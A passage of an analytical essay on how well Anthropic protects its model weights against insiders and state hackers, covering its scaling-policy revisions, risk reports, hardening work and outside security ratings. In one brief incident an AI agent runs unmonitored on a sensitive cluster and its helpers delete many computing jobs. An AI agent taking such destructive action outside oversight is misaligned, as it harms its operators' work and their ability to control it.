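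Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, made the same point about the amendment. He doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from their partners or that their executives would approve a theft. He also read "insider" to include people at partner companies. Habryka and the people he had asked took it to mean only Anthropic's own staff. Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, instead of the 50 to 100 Habryka had assumed.

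Karnofsky answered that he had meant people with authorized access to the weights. He didn't think thousands of people at the partners had such access, and expected most people who had it to be inside Anthropic. Even after asking around, he wasn't sure why the policy referred to access to systems instead. On his reading, ASL-3 covered cloud workers who could touch the machines but weren't authorized to access the weights. He had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against them, but said he didn't know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls.

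The definition of "sophisticated insider" also matters for Greenblatt's objection. If the term covers everyone with access to the systems, the amendment may answer Habryka, but it excludes a lot of people, as Greenblatt feared. Karnofsky's narrower definition excludes far fewer people, but it means Anthropic has to be secure against the cloud workers Habryka was worried about.

It remained unclear whether Claude's weights are protected from staff at the companies that host them. One commenter defended the hosts, saying that Amazon's Nitro system gives even the most privileged Amazon staff no way to see customers' data. The security firm NCC Group had reviewed the system and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections. Nitro is good evidence that a single data center employee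 could not walk up to a server and take the weights. It is weaker evidence that a team with an executive's support would fail, and nobody in the exchange could cite a test of that case on the machines that run Claude.

A state could try the same route by recruiting or planting people at a host, but ASL-3 does not cover targeted state attacks, wherever they start. Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version of the policy. Anthropic called that version, which came in February 2026, a "comprehensive rewrite."

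## 2026: Anthropic's admissions and the outside ratings

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a model that dramatically sped up AI progress would have needed at least ASL-4 security, which Anthropic said would protect its weights against states. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, drops that promise. It separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what the company thinks every leading developer should do, and it puts protection against states in the second group.

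| What the model can do | Security in Anthropic's own plan | Security it recommends for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 or better | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Significantly help expert teams make new types that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | At least as strong as ASL-3 | Roughly SL4 |
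| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Research projects on extreme security, and monitoring of all critical AI development | Roughly SL4 |

### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Anthropic wrote of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It described a collective action problem in which a company that paused to build safeguards while others carried on would lose its ability to do safety research, and the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic admitted that this had not happened yet. It also made some commitments that apply only when it is confident that its competitors are following the recommendations too.

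This argument applies only partly to theft. A state can steal from whichever lab is easiest to rob, so SL4 at Anthropic alone would achieve little if less secure labs had equally good models. It would achieve much more if no other lab could match Anthropic's model. A company can also improve its security without pausing, although the cost might still slow it down, as Ladish expected.

The recommendation for the last row also looks too low. Anthropic wants developers to show that stolen weights would not help any team, even one backed by a top-tier state, cause a catastrophe, and it thinks this would require about SL4. A model that could automate AI research would be an obvious target for a state's top-priority operations, which only SL5 is meant to stop.

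### Impossible, or too slow and expensive?

In an online discussion, one commenter questioned whether stopping state hackers was unachievable, since the US government already used Claude to process classified information. The commenter argued that a server safe enough for that was safe enough to store the weights. Someone replied that the government's servers were probably reasonably secure, but that Anthropic also kept the weights in many data centers connected to the internet. To stop, this person said, Anthropic would have to shut down its consumer product and lose, at a guess, 99 percent of its income.

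The commenter accepted this for models sold to the public but thought a lab could still do its future AI research on protected servers. The reply was that building those servers would halt the company's frontier training for months, if not years.

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) supports the point about the other data centers. Claude Gov, the version for national security work, ran on the best-protected servers, in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, but its best model was Sonnet 4.5. The most valuable weights, those of Anthropic's most capable model, Opus 4.6, were on the ordinary commercial services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

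Another participant doubted that even the controls used for Top Secret information would be enough, because states steal classified information fairly regularly. In December, US officials suspected hackers tied to China of breaching several agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). Nobody in the discussion showed that SL5 was possible, but the objections to defending against ordinary state espionage were mostly about time and money.

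### The February admission

The February report was the first of the regular Risk Reports that version 3 requires. It excludes the same attackers as the 2025 standard, but Anthropic gives a different reason. In 2025 it expected Claude to add little to these groups' ability to do harm. Now it conceded that stopping sophisticated insiders and states with new zero-day attacks "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved."

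The wording about which attackers are covered had not become much clearer. Like the 2025 policy, one appendix excludes only state programs that specifically target Anthropic. But the next description of the protections covers "most non-state attackers," so it is unclear whether Anthropic still promises to stop broad state hacking campaigns. The definition of a sophisticated insider also still depends on access to "systems that process model weights," a phrase that Habryka and Karnofsky had interpreted very differently.

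Anthropic listed ten notable controls, including the egress limits and two-party approval it had described in 2025. It also said that employees with privileged cloud access must log in again every hour and that sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved network locations. The location check should make a stolen login useless on the thief's own computer, but it would not stop a state attacker who had taken over an approved machine inside the network.

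### The April hardening effort

In early April, Anthropic's security team decided that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defenses. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives three causes: Mythos was capable enough to be a target for well-resourced attackers, AI agents were doing far more work inside the company, and Anthropic was adding new infrastructure quickly. The team then directed a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary.

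About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. The block restricts where data can go, which an egress limit does not, so a thief also has to find an approved connection or hide the data in traffic that has to leave, such as answers to customers. Anthropic also reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights. This leaves a foreign intelligence service fewer employees worth recruiting and fewer accounts worth hijacking, though Anthropic did not say how many still have that access.

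The collective action problem did not stop Anthropic from making these large improvements without waiting for its competitors. But the effort was temporary, and the company did not claim that it made defending against state attackers feasible.

### What the August report added

The second Risk Report, published in August, runs 186 pages and covers February to July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an analysis by the security blog ai.rud.is, sophisticated insiders and states with new zero-day attacks remained out of scope. Anthropic added that no frontier AI developer, itself included, could currently stop them. It can't see its competitors' internal security, so its claim about them is an informed guess.

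Anthropic also expects the task to get harder, for three reasons:

- It keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies, which gives attackers more places to break in.
- Models are improving faster than defenses, so attackers who want the weights are becoming more capable than the defenses can reliably handle.
- Stricter customer checks and defenses against distillation make it harder to get Claude's abilities in other ways, so stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

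The first problem is partly Anthropic's choice, since Anthropic decides where to run Claude, and the problem gives some support to Habryka's worry about cloud hosts. Protection against the third was probably still limited in August, because the new distillation defenses covered only Fable 5 and Anthropic considered them "not yet highly robust."

The blog's author, a critic of some of Anthropic's decisions, also points out that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable has more filters that block dangerous requests. A thief who copied Fable's weights would get Mythos without the filters. Because Fable is generally available, its weights have to be on servers that answer ordinary customers. Restricting Mythos therefore protects against misuse through Anthropic's service but does little to protect the weights.

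Two incidents raise doubts about how quickly Anthropic would notice a theft. In April, contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, which was reachable for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody accessed any weights. In the other case, an employee ran an AI agent on a cluster with very sensitive resources, outside the company's automated monitoring. Anthropic found out only after one of the agent's helpers deleted many computing jobs.

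Neither incident tested the systems meant to detect weights leaving the network. But an egress limit helps only if somebody notices the copying in time, and in both cases people missed activity they should have noticed.

Outsiders can learn less about the ten controls from the August report than from the February one. In August, Anthropic redacted caveats on six controls without showing which six, whereas in February it had marked a redaction on only one, two-party approval. Still, thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was grateful that the company had voluntarily disclosed so much, some of it "rather alarming." His view was moderately positive, provided that Anthropic had not left out the worst.

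### A deadline that may come too late

Version 3 also requires a public list of safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Anthropic can change. In April 2026, Anthropic reported in the roadmap that it had begun two ambitious security research projects, one of them a mock research environment with extreme security. On May 5, the company moved the first deadline from May 15 to September 30 to put more people on general hardening. It also wrote that, after early discussions, it was "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive.

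By October 19 Anthropic had a prototype of its main research systems under extreme security and had run real workloads there to see how much productivity would fall. It had not built physical security to match. It now planned to put some systems that run models into isolated environments "in the near future," which sounds more hopeful than its view in May. The tests could help settle how much strict security slows research. Aschenbrenner had offered only his illustrative 90 percent on that question, and Anthropic has not published a figure.

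The second project checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic mainly wants to detect tampering, but the same check could make it harder for a thief to disguise stolen data as Claude's answers.

Anthropic's main hardening goal is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 1, 2027. It added data center and platform security to the list in October. An earlier goal, due on January 1, is to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for signs of theft or sabotage. That might have caught the unmonitored agent.

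In the same roadmap, Anthropic says AI could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but its listed examples do not include the July hardening goal. If the early date is right, Anthropic could still be several months from finishing the hardening program when it has the kind of model for which it recommends SL4, and the program doesn't promise SL4 even when finished.

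The date depends on how Anthropic defines the threshold. In February the test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, has two tests. The first is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is met if the rate of AI progress doubles, plausibly due in large part to automated research.

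METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to a private version of the August report and other unpublished data when it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but METR thought those models might plausibly have crossed the early warning threshold already.

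### The December ratings

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that outside assessments had placed both Anthropic and OpenAI at SL3 or slightly below it (ynet, *חשש בארה"ב*, 2026). Its sources were two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the story (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, 2026). Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3."

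Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments and said RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. But in its own reports, Anthropic already concedes the main point about state attackers. The more important disagreement is over whether it also falls short of SL3.

A rating below SL3 would not necessarily mean that Anthropic had broken its ASL-3 promise, because the two are different standards. RAND's SL3 requires protection against insiders whom ASL-3 leaves out, so Anthropic could miss SL3 because of those insiders and still be highly protected against criminal gangs. If the missing protections were against outside hackers, the rating would be much harder to reconcile with the promise. The press accounts don't say which protections were missing.

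The ratings suggest slow progress. In February 2024 Ladish had guessed that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. Nearly three years later, two of the leading labs were still near the top of that range. The models had also become more tempting to steal. Two days before the story, the National Security Agency had warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies threatened some encryption, although officials saw no immediate or widespread threat. A state that stole the models behind those discoveries might be able to repeat them.

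Rosen said better security would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more strictly and giving fewer employees access to sensitive information. Mehta (2026) writes in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that these measures could slow development of new models. Rosen also wanted the government to share classified threat assessments and expertise with the companies.

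Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who had led intelligence operations at the NSA, thought the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more." In her view, their spending on security didn't match their warnings about AI. Her call for a requirement fits Anthropic's own collective action argument, since a rule would bind its competitors too.

### What an outside rating can show

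Outsiders can find some of a company's weaknesses without seeing its internal systems. Anthropic has published which attackers it does not protect against, and it openly serves its best public models over the internet. Outsiders can also interview current and former staff. This evidence is enough to rule out SL5 and to make SL4 very unlikely.

It is much weaker evidence for deciding whether Anthropic meets SL3 or falls slightly short. Assessors could rate Anthropic too low by missing a secret control, or too high by trusting one that doesn't work. To check, they would need to inspect Anthropic's settings and logs and try to break in. METR's access to unpublished data shows that Anthropic can allow deeper scrutiny, but that review covered automated research, not the protection of weights.

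### Will the new auditors check weight security?

In September 2026, Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose voluntary commitments include working with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

It is unclear whether the accord requires the independent evaluators to examine weight security. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes their subject as its models and safety practices, which could include weight security. A METR team has begun to receive access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. But Anthropic asks for expertise in testing what models can do and in how such tests go wrong, and someone very good at that may not know how to find a hidden route out of a data center.

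The evaluators' independence is another problem. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that Anthropic pays Accenture for its work but thinks pooled or government funding would be better. She added that no standards for this kind of evaluation existed as of September. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments could fund embedded evaluators and protect their independence.

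In June, Anthropic had proposed binding rules in its Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026). They would require frontier developers to test their models for certain catastrophic risks, show how they have reduced those risks, publish the results and answer to a government agency with power to act. The framework's outline of these duties doesn't mention weight theft separately. An agency could cover it anyway by asking whether a model's safeguards would still work if someone stole the weights, a question Anthropic already includes in its recommendations for the industry.
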